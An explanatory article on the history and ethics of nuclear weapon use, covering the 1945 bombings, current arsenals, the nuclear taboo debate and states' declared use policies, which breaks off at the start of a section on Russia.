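# When the use of nuclear weapons has been argued to be permissible, and the taboo against it

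## Nuclear weapons, the record since 1945 and the exceptions that have been claimed

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or missile warhead that gets its explosive energy from atomic nuclei, by splitting heavy ones (fission) and, in the more powerful designs, by fusing light ones as well. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan, one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and one on Nagasaki three days later. Nine states now hold about 12,000 nuclear weapons, but no state has used one in war since Nagasaki. Many scholars think this is partly because of a moral prohibition, the nuclear taboo. Governments, lawyers, strategists and philosophers have nonetheless argued that some uses would be permissible.

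### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 600 metres above the city at 8:15 a.m. with the energy of 16 kilotons (16,000 tons) of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb exploded at 503 metres with the energy of 21 kilotons. About half of each bomb's energy became blast, 35 per cent heat and 15 per cent radiation, according to *A Brief Description* (2014), the handbook of the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, a Japanese-American body that follows the survivors' health.

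The blast wrecked wooden houses out to 2 kilometres, burying people or hitting them with debris and broken glass. The heat fatally burned anyone without cover within about 1.2 kilometres and burned bare skin more than 3 kilometres away. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* records that in Hiroshima the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes before the explosion, and nearly all the schoolchildren were working outdoors to clear firebreaks. Radiation killed more slowly, by destroying the bone marrow that makes blood cells, and those deaths peaked about a month after the attacks.

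Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, did comparatively little harm. Both bombs burst high in the air, and most of the debris rose with the fireball and dispersed. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* puts the highest fallout doses at 0.02 gray in Hiroshima and 0.24 gray in Nagasaki. A dose of about 2.5 gray kills half of the people who receive it and get no medical care. Fallout is more dangerous when a bomb bursts at ground level, because the explosion throws up contaminated soil.

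Nobody knows how many people died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because military records burned, whole families died, and both cities held unknown numbers of forced labourers. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), traces most published totals to two sources. American military and government teams in the 1940s estimated about 110,000 deaths in the two cities together. Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s, who tried to include Korean labourers and commuters, estimated about 210,000. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two estimates, and he advises suspicion of any argument that holds under only one of them.

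### The original justification

The best-known defence of the bombings came from Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War in 1945. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) argued that destroying the cities was "our least abhorrent choice", given the fighting that lay ahead. Japan had lost most of its navy but still had about five million men under arms, and in July its government had rejected an ultimatum to surrender. The United States planned to land on the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November and on the main island of Honshu in the spring of 1946. Stimson had been told that the campaign might leave more than a million members of the American forces dead, wounded or missing, and he expected Japanese losses to be much larger. He thought only a tremendous shock would make the Emperor and his military advisers surrender. His advisory committee had considered a demonstration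 in an uninhabited place but rejected it, because a dud would have damaged the effort to obtain a surrender and there were no bombs to spare.

Truman administration officials commissioned the article to answer critics and quell public doubts, and McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it, according to the History News Network.

The argument's weakest point is the figure of a million. *Hiroshima Revisited*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that revisionist historians have dismissed it as a rationalisation after the fact. The wartime record gives them a good deal of support. When President Truman met his military chiefs on 18 June 1945, General George Marshall declined to give a total and said only that casualties in the first thirty days on Kyushu should not exceed the 31,000 suffered in the Luzon campaign in the Philippines, as American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision*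 recounts. Planners estimated 46,000 dead and 170,000 wounded for the longest version of the campaign, from Kyushu to the Tokyo plain, according to Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb*. Larger estimates also circulated. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes a June 1945 memorandum in which a senior army planner derided former President Herbert Hoover's estimate of 500,000.

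The lower figures don't refute Stimson's argument, but 46,000 American dead is fewer than even the lowest estimate of the number of people the bombs killed. The claim that the bombs saved lives overall therefore depends on how many Japanese would have died in an invasion, or under continued blockade and firebombing, and on how long the war would have lasted.

Stimson also wrote that the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 caused more casualties than the attack on Hiroshima. Whether it killed more people depends on which estimate is used. The Tokyo raid killed about 90,000 people, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945), which is more than the American estimate for Hiroshima (70,000) but less than the later one (140,000). The comparison explains much of the officials' thinking. Stimson never heard a responsible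 member of the government suggest that the bomb should not be used, and he called it as legitimate as any other explosive weapon of modern war. Marshall did worry that careless use might bring opprobrium. But most of these men did not think they were making an exception to a rule, because no special rule about nuclear weapons existed yet.

### Yield and the present arsenals

Yield is the energy of an explosion, and one kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that American weapons today range from 0.3 kilotons, the lowest setting of the B61-12 bomb, to 455 kilotons, the yield of the W88 submarine warhead. The Hiroshima bomb was about 50 times as powerful as the B61-12 at that setting, and the W88 is 28 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

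Damage grows more slowly than yield. The radius at which a blast reaches a given strength rises with the cube root of the energy, provided the height of the burst rises in the same proportion as the radius. If the 16-kiloton Hiroshima bomb wrecked wooden houses out to 2 kilometres, a 0.3-kiloton bomb would wreck them out to about half a kilometre and a 455-kiloton bomb to about 6. An 8-kiloton warhead, which the United States also deploys and which officials call low-yield, would wreck them out to 1.6 kilometres, an area little more than a third smaller than at Hiroshima.

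Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

| State | First test | Usable warheads | Of these, deployed | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
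| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All nine | | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them, nearly all Russian or American, are on high alert. The usable warheads together have the explosive power of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

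The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The usable stock grew by about 130 during 2025. New START, the last treaty that limited Russian and American forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and in March President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the French arsenal, as SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes the yearly count.)

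### The vocabulary of use

Strategic weapons are long-range weapons, mostly for striking an enemy's homeland. Tactical weapons have a shorter range, and often a lower yield, and are for battlefield or regional targets. Russia has roughly 1,800 tactical warheads in storage, and the United States has about 200 in all. The label is not a reliable guide to the size of the explosion. The B61-12 bomb counts as tactical when a fighter carries it and as strategic when a B-2 bomber does, and its highest setting, 50 kilotons, is three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

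Strategists also distinguish attacks by what they are meant to destroy. Counterforce attacks target military forces, above all the enemy's nuclear weapons, while countervalue attacks target cities and industry. The distinction is less clear when a base or headquarters is inside a city, as one was at Hiroshima.

First use means using a nuclear weapon before the opponent has used one, and second use means using one in reply to a nuclear attack. Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm in return. Bunn (2026) observes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that deterrence makes it hard to imagine a rational decision to start a nuclear war. But a leader facing a devastating defeat might still believe that a limited strike would avert it, and that the weapons held in reserve would deter the enemy from retaliating.

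Possessing nuclear weapons, threatening to use them and using them are different acts. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald counts only dropping or launching a weapon outside testing as use, and treats deterrence, threats and alliance guarantees as other ways states rely on their arsenals. An argument for one of these acts does not necessarily justify the others. Someone can believe that nuclear arsenals have prevented wars and that firing even one warhead would be wrong, but they then have to explain what it means to threaten something they consider wrong.

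### Three kinds of permission and four moral tests

People debating nuclear use often confuse whether a strike would be morally permissible, whether it would be lawful and whether a state's policy provides for it. Tannenwald's example of the 1991 Gulf War helps to distinguish these questions. The United States could have used a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert, where few civilians would have died, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to reply with. A philosopher would ask whether the low civilian toll was enough to make such a strike right. A lawyer would look to treaties and customary rules, some of which protect soldiers too. A military planner would look to the president's orders and to doctrine, the goals and missions that guide how a state deploys and uses its weapons.

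A state's policy on using nuclear weapons can differ from what moral theory or law would allow. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and repeated the promise in November 2025, so its stated policy rules out even a first use that some moral theory might excuse. Another state may plan for strikes that a court would find unlawful.

Most of the moral argument draws on the just war tradition, a body of thought about when states may go to war and how they may fight. Four of its tests matter here:

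- **Discrimination** allows attacks only on military targets, never on civilians.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain.
- **Necessity** requires that no less harmful means would achieve the same legitimate military purpose.
- **Last resort** requires that reasonable alternatives have failed or would plainly fail. Traditionally it governs the decision to go to war, but writers on nuclear weapons also apply it to the decision to use them.

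Stimson's argument is mainly about proportionality and necessity, and it is weak on discrimination. Burr's documents include the notes of Stimson's advisory committee, whose members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, and his reading is hard to reject, since the committee wanted the greatest possible psychological effect. A defender of the bombings can argue that the stakes were high enough to override the requirement of discrimination, but it is much harder to argue that the attacks met it.

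Whether the bombings were a last resort is more open to dispute. In a memorandum of 2 July 1945, Stimson advised Truman that an offer to let Japan keep its monarchy would substantially improve the chances of surrender. The Allies' ultimatum of 26 July did not mention the Emperor. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian Herbert Feis accepted that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the bombs, an invasion or a Soviet declaration of war. But Stimson had seen no sign that Japan would accept unconditional surrender, and Burr still lists the effect of an offer on the monarchy among the questions that historians dispute. The moral verdict depends more on what American leaders could have known in July than on what later research has found.

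### The exceptions

Bunn lists several motives leaders may have for first use, including pre-empting an attack that seems imminent, stopping a rival from gaining dangerous capabilities, winning an offensive war, coercing an adversary and firing weapons before the enemy can destroy them. Having such a motive does not make use permissible, and the serious arguments for permissibility concentrate on three situations. The bombings of 1945 fit none of the three neatly, because American survival was not in doubt, Japan had made no nuclear attack, and the bombs fell on cities.

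- **Survival of the state.** A country facing conquest or destruction may use nuclear weapons if nothing else will save it. The philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency, a threat so grave and close that it may override the ban on attacking civilians, supplies the best-known moral version.
- **Retaliation.** A country that has suffered a nuclear attack, or on some versions a chemical or biological one, may answer with nuclear weapons to make the attacker stop.
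- **Limited strikes on military targets.** A country may use one or a few weapons, usually of low yield, against forces far from civilians, because such a strike could satisfy discrimination and proportionality.

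## How the taboo is thought to restrain states

Survival, retaliation and limited strikes can be exceptions only if there is a rule against using nuclear weapons. No such rule existed in 1945, but by 1991 an American government at war with a non-nuclear enemy barely discussed its nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks that a moral prohibition, or "taboo", developed between those dates, and that nobody can explain without it why nuclear weapons haven't been used in war since Nagasaki. She doesn't claim that it explains all or even most of the restraint, and she allows that luck played a part.

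### What makes it a taboo

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a belief about using nuclear weapons first, not as the fact that nobody has done so. If every government had held back purely out of fear, there would be no taboo, but the record of non-use would be the same. That record alone therefore can't show whether a taboo exists.

A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong. A taboo is an especially forceful norm. People treat it as absolute, take it for granted and expect terrible consequences if anyone breaks it. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, adds that the nuclear taboo is a bright line, which using even a very small bomb would cross. She admits that the taboo is unusual because it lets some states own nuclear weapons and rehearse using them.

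She keeps the word "taboo" mainly because leaders who felt constrained used it themselves. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, wanted to "remove the taboo" and complained about it for years. He had no obvious motive to invent an obstacle to his own policy.

### How nuclear weapons came to be a class apart

About 86 per cent of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Tannenwald, the war had left two precedents for how atomic bombs might be treated. One was the bombing of cities, which the US Air Force planned to continue with atomic bombs. The other was poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not on the battlefields of the Second. In June 1945 some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb suggested that the public might come to see it as it saw gas. American officials feared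 this, and after the war they played down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because radiation could lead people to compare the bomb to gas.

Truman, who had ordered the bombings, helped set atomic weapons apart from conventional ones. He stopped further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki, gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission and reserved the decision to use them for the president. In 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for eliminating atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". Two years later a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. The definition covered even small atomic bombs but excluded large conventional ones.

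The Soviet Union had a larger conventional army and depended less on nuclear weapons, so it gained from stigmatising them. A petition from the communist-led World Peace Council in 1950 gathered 500 million signatures. From 1954, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests brought scientists, churches, students and housewives into a worldwide protest movement. Radioactive strontium had turned up in milk, and people began to see the bomb less as a big explosive and more as a poison. By the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters they opposed first use. In the 1960s, the non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, used their new majority in the General Assembly to pass resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity.

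The US government resisted the taboo, and in October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". For about five years Dulles argued in public and in private that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false, but he failed to persuade people. In 1958 Eisenhower told his advisers that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion.

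This history is hard for realists to explain, because they hold that international norms reflect the interests of powerful states, and the United States, the most powerful, opposed the taboo. But the Soviet Union was also powerful, and the taboo served its interests. Tannenwald replies that Soviet propaganda worked because Western protesters and developing countries held similar views for their own reasons. That is plausible, though it is hard to know how much the antinuclear movement would have achieved without Soviet help.

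### Three effects

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects of the taboo. One, the regulative effect, restrains states from doing something they might otherwise do. Dulles was describing this effect when he told the National Security Council in March 1953 that, with world opinion as it was, "we could not use an A-bomb".

Constitutive effects shape how people classify things and see themselves. Examples are the category of weapons of mass destruction and the idea that civilised countries don't use such weapons. When someone asked John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, about using tactical nuclear weapons in the Gulf War, he reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". His answer appealed to the kind of country the United States is rather than to the consequences of using the weapons.

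The taboo also has side effects, called permissive effects. People direct so much disapproval at nuclear weapons that they pay less attention to other kinds of destruction. In the Gulf War, the United States and its allies used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast. They also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians later died of disease and lack of food, water and medical care. If the case against nuclear weapons is that they kill civilians, the taboo fits that case badly, because it forbids a nuclear strike on troops in an empty desert but does little to discourage bombing a power station that keeps a city's water clean.

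### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

To test her account, Tannenwald looked at wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without much fear of nuclear retaliation. If only strategy mattered, the records should show leaders weighing escalation, targets, stockpiles and military results. If there was a taboo, the records should also show leaders treating moral disapproval as a reason not to use the weapons, or calling their use simply wrong.

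**Korea.** North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in November Chinese troops entered the war and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but could do little to threaten the United States. A purely strategic explanation explains well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought that the stockpile was too small to use in Asia, that Korea offered few useful targets and that an indecisive atomic attack would weaken deterrence elsewhere.

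But officials also worried about revulsion. One State Department officer warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", even if it achieved no more than ordinary bombing would. When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to object. Truman later said that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

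Eisenhower took office in 1953 with a stalemated war in Korea and a stockpile that had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187. He was more willing to use them, as a strategist would expect. He called them "simply another weapon in our arsenal", and in May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, if the truce talks broke down. A few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms. That spring Eisenhower and Dulles talked more about the taboo than about Soviet retaliation, and Tannenwald concludes that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual resort to the bomb. The documents show that both men felt the taboo as an obstacle, but they can't show that it would have held, because the plan was still in place when the fighting ended.

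Tannenwald also suspects that inhibitions lay behind the supposed shortage of targets. Officers who wanted to use the bomb saw many more targets than those who didn't. In 1951 a research group found many large targets but reported that American forces were ill-prepared to attack them. Tannenwald traces this lack of preparation partly to Truman's earlier reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. She may be right, but she is treating evidence for the rival explanation as evidence for the taboo, and that needs firmer support than she gives.

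The United States lost the Vietnam War without using a nuclear weapon, although it had enough warheads and plenty of suitable targets, such as bridges, ports and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, said later that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with this restraint. He thought that nuclear strikes on such targets might even have killed fewer people than the war did. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which he would consider using nuclear weapons. When the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group in 1968 to study nuclear options for defending the besieged base at Khe Sanh, officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak.

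Strategic concerns could also explain US restraint in Vietnam. Nuclear strikes might have brought China into the war, and defeating China might have required more nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs rated this danger lower than civilian officials did, but it was a real reason to hold back.

That explanation doesn't account for the case of Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military. In 1965 Cohen described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. One used a nuclear explosion over the battlefield but would have had only conventional effects on the target, and another used a nuclear explosion in the United States. The planners opposed them all. The story rests on Cohen's own memoir, and he was promoting these ideas and resented the rejection. If it is accurate, though, it is the best evidence in any of the three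 cases that officials objected to nuclear explosions as such, regardless of the harm they did.

President Nixon had no scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his advisers drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald thinks the taboo restrained Nixon because other people held it. But the protests were against escalating the war in general, so they are weaker evidence of a taboo against nuclear weapons specifically.

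The Gulf War is the weakest of the three tests, because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. When Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked about nuclear options in October 1990, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes". In December, President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons.

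A strategist would have predicted the same restraint, since conventional forces were enough. Tannenwald objects that this doesn't explain why nuclear weapons should be the last resort, behind conventional weapons that can do similar damage. The taboo would explain this, but so would fear of setting a precedent. She accepts that by 1991 worry about the long-term consequences of nuclear use had become hard to separate from the taboo.

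### Convention, tradition and self-interest

*An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling's 2005 Nobel lecture, describes the restraint as a convention. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. For the convention to hold, people only have to see that "no nuclear weapons" is a line everybody can recognise, while "only small nuclear weapons" gives no natural place to stop. They don't have to believe that a small nuclear bomb is more wicked than a large conventional one. People sometimes compared using a small nuclear weapon to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink.

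A convention of this kind can strengthen with age. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took him to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment in non-use, which anyone who used a nuclear weapon would throw away. States can also keep a convention without admitting to it. In the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on giving aircraft the ability to drop conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear.

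The political scientist T. V. Paul (2009), in *The tradition of non-use of nuclear weapons*, prefers the word "tradition", by which he means a "time-honored obligation" that all nuclear states have kept. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, Paul argues that states deter themselves from using nuclear weapons because the consequences would be so horrendous that any state responsible for them would badly damage its reputation.

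Realists think self-interest is enough to explain why states haven't used nuclear weapons. On this view, leaders fear retaliation, have better weapons for the job, or worry that other states will follow their example. Tannenwald considers Scott Sagan's version a strong one. Sagan calls non-use a tradition and explains it by prudence, including concern about precedent. The political scientist John Mueller goes further, arguing that industrialised countries had already lost interest in major war, so nuclear weapons made little difference. His argument can't explain restraint in the many smaller wars that nuclear states fought.

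Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, complain that scholars have lumped these explanations into two camps, rational and moral, and so missed differences inside each. An objection to killing civilians, for example, is not the same as an objection to nuclear weapons. The best way to separate the explanations is to ask where each would stop working:

| Explanation | Why leaders hold back | Where it should stop restraining them |
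|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its ally would retaliate | Against an isolated enemy without nuclear weapons |
| Military usefulness | Other weapons work as well or better | Where a nuclear weapon would clearly work better |
| Fear of precedent | Other states would copy them | Where leaders care little about the distant future |
| Reputation | Other people would condemn them | Where they could keep the use secret or expect others to excuse it |
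| Protection of civilians | Too many civilians would die | Against ships at sea or troops in a desert |
| Taboo | Using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself | Where neither the leaders nor anyone they answer to shares the belief |

States' restraint towards opponents who could not retaliate is strong evidence that deterrence does not fully explain why nuclear weapons have not been used. Besides the three American cases, Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. But this evidence does not rule out the other explanations. Britain won with conventional forces, and any of these states might have feared damage to its reputation.

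Fear of setting a precedent might explain nuclear restraint in 1991, but not how that restraint began. Tannenwald found little evidence of this fear in American records from the early 1950s, and Schelling could not recall it being important in the Korean War either.

Schelling describes how American arms controllers and energy analysts all rejected a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. He saw them reject it without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. The wish to protect civilians can't explain this hostility, because the explosions would have hurt nobody. A taboo would explain it, and so would a convention, if the experts feared that harmless explosions would get the world used to harmful ones.

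The two remaining explanations, reputation and the taboo, overlap. Using a nuclear weapon damages a government's reputation only if other people disapprove, so Paul's reputational explanation depends on somebody holding a moral belief much like the one Tannenwald describes. Paul's version fits Eisenhower and Nixon, who didn't think nuclear use was wrong but expected others to condemn it. Tannenwald's fits McNamara, who insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with his opposition. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans, which casts doubt on how widely the public shares the belief.

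Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, a democracy whose leaders have to care about public opinion. Tannenwald accepts that the United States is therefore an easier case for her theory than a dictatorship would be.

### Exceptions, war plans and luck

Goddard and Larkin report that scholars disagree about whether a prohibition can be a taboo if people accept exceptions to it. Harald Müller says it cannot, because a taboo by definition forbids something in all circumstances. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery compare the nuclear taboo to the taboo on killing, which most people think allows for self-defence.

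Tannenwald defines the taboo as a ban on first use, so a state that answers a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons doesn't break it. First use to ensure national survival is harder to reconcile with the taboo, but even officials who found nuclear weapons abhorrent allowed for it. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea, called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or to save the homeland. Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during much of the Vietnam War, said he would never have taken part in ordering a first strike, except possibly in response to a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe.

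A prohibition with a few narrow exceptions can still restrain leaders a great deal. But the United States was not fighting for its survival in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf, so those wars did not test whether the taboo would hold in such a case. Israel comes closer to a test, because its leaders often believed that the country's existence was in danger. Tannenwald cites the historian Avner Cohen's view that moral reluctance, as well as prudence, made them hesitate to consider nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973. But they too regarded the weapons as usable in the last resort. The evidence therefore supports a strong presumption against first use, but gives little reason to expect an absolute ban to hold in a desperate war.

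Critics also ask how there can be a taboo on something that states constantly prepare to do. In 1954 NATO, the American-led alliance, authorised its commanders to plan for the prompt use of nuclear weapons, whether or not the enemy had used them. Tannenwald answers that governments keep such plans to deter attack, and that a president may never intend to carry them out. McNamara and Rusk privately opposed first use while serving an alliance that threatened it, which shows that a plan is poor evidence of what a leader would do. Still, planning does refute the strongest version of the claim, that nuclear use has become unthinkable, because thousands of people plan for it as their job. Tannenwald herself does not go that far, and says the taboo is not yet fully robust.

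Luck is also part of the reason nuclear weapons have gone unused for so long. In 1950 the landing at Inchon rescued American and South Korean forces before anyone had to decide whether to use atomic bombs to save them. In 1953 China agreed to a truce within weeks of the atomic plan's approval. Schelling thinks Eisenhower might have authorised short-range nuclear weapons against a Chinese invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait in 1955, but China never sent one.

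The absence of nuclear use since 1945 proves little about how strongly states are restrained. If leaders had faced ten serious occasions for nuclear use in that time, each with an independent one-in-ten chance that they would go ahead, the chance of no use at all would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. If the chance on each occasion were only one in a hundred, it would be about 90 per cent. Non-use is therefore only about two and a half times as likely at the lower risk. Ten is an invented number, but the real number of serious occasions is probably not in the hundreds, and years without one add little evidence.

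Early luck may have helped to create the taboo, so the two are not simply competing explanations. Tannenwald lists repetition among the taboo's causes, because when states go on not using a weapon, for whatever reason, people come to feel that states ought not to use it. She thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Schelling wondered whether Nixon would have cared about the tradition if Truman had already broken it in Korea, and answered that "we do not know".

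## The conditions nuclear-armed states have declared

Only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, China and India, have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and India's promise has an exception. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Pakistan and North Korea reserve the option of using them first. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it has never explained when it would use them.

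A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. It isn't a war plan, and no outside body enforces it. Most declaratory policies include a negative security assurance, a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them. These assurances usually cover members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has pledged not to acquire them.

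Current American policy is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Russia's is in its Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024. The other governments have set out their policies in speeches, laws, press statements and interviews.

| State | Text and date | When it might use nuclear weapons | What it rules out |
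|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Posture review, 2022 | "Extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of itself, its allies and partners | Use or threats against non-nuclear NPT members that keep their non-proliferation obligations |
| Russia | Deterrence policy, November 2024 | After an attack with weapons of mass destruction; after conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus; on warning of some attacks | Nothing in this text |
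| China | Declaration of 1964, repeated November 2025 | Only after a nuclear attack | All first use; any use or threat against non-nuclear states |
| France | Presidential speeches, 2020 and 2026 | A threat to its vital interests, possibly with a single warning strike first | Use against non-nuclear NPT members that keep their non-proliferation obligations |
| United Kingdom | Integrated Review, 2021 | "Extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies | Much the same as the United States, with a right to reconsider |
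| India | Doctrine of 2003 | After a nuclear attack on India or its forces anywhere, or a major chemical or biological one | Other first use; use against non-nuclear states |
| Pakistan | No published doctrine | Reportedly, after losing much of its territory or forces, or under economic strangulation or internal destabilisation | Use against non-nuclear states |
| North Korea | Law of September 2022 | After, or just before, several kinds of attack; to take the initiative in a war; in a crisis that threatens the state | Use against non-nuclear states, unless they join a nuclear state's attack |
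| Israel | None | Not declared | Not declared |

### The American formula

American presidents since the 1990s have ordered periodic reviews of nuclear policy. George W. Bush's administration kept its 2002 review secret, but newspapers obtained it that March. Bleek's *Nuclear Posture Review Leaks; Outlines Targets, Contingencies* reports that the review listed seven countries against which the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons: Russia, China, Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria. The United States might use them, for example, if Iraq attacked Israel, if North Korea attacked South Korea, or in a confrontation with China over Taiwan. It might also use them to destroy targets that could survive other weapons, such as deep bunkers.

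The last five countries on the list were non-nuclear members of the NPT, and the United States had promised not to use nuclear weapons against such states. A State Department spokesman reaffirmed that promise in February, but added that after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical and biological weapons, "we will not rule out any specific type of military response". This was a large exception to the promise. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seemed to widen it when he listed high explosives among weapons of mass destruction. Former Clinton officials told Bleek's publication that the review was only a modest shift, and that the 1994 review had also discussed plans for North Korea and Taiwan. The leak probably revealed more about existing planning than about any new willingness to use the weapons.

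In 2010, Barack Obama's administration declared that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". It promised not to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear NPT members that complied with their non-proliferation obligations. This promise applied even if such a state attacked with chemical or biological weapons, in which case the United States would respond with conventional force. The administration reserved the right to change the promise if biological weapons became dangerous enough.

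Donald Trump's first administration kept both formulas in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) but added that extreme circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure, on nuclear forces, and on the systems that command those forces or warn of attack. Defense News' *Yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) reported that, according to two of the review's main drafters, none of this changed when a president might order a nuclear strike. Their claim had some basis, because the 2010 policy already allowed a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks by nuclear-armed states. But the 2018 policy widened the reservation about biological weapons to cover any technology for a non-nuclear strategic attack. That weakened the promise to non-nuclear states,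 since the government could now withdraw it over a new cyberweapon, for example.

In January 2017, as the outgoing vice president, Joe Biden said that the "sole purpose" of the American arsenal should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. He did not adopt this policy as president, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes in *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*. His 2022 review calls deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the weapons, which leaves room for other roles. It omits the 2018 examples and the right to adjust the assurance, but for states outside the assurance it keeps "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter other attacks with strategic effect. Its one example of an extreme circumstance is a conflict with two nuclear-armed states at nearly the same time.

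That wording still stands. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials previewing a new nuclear strategy in August 2026 confirmed that declaratory policy would not change.

### Russia's moving threshold

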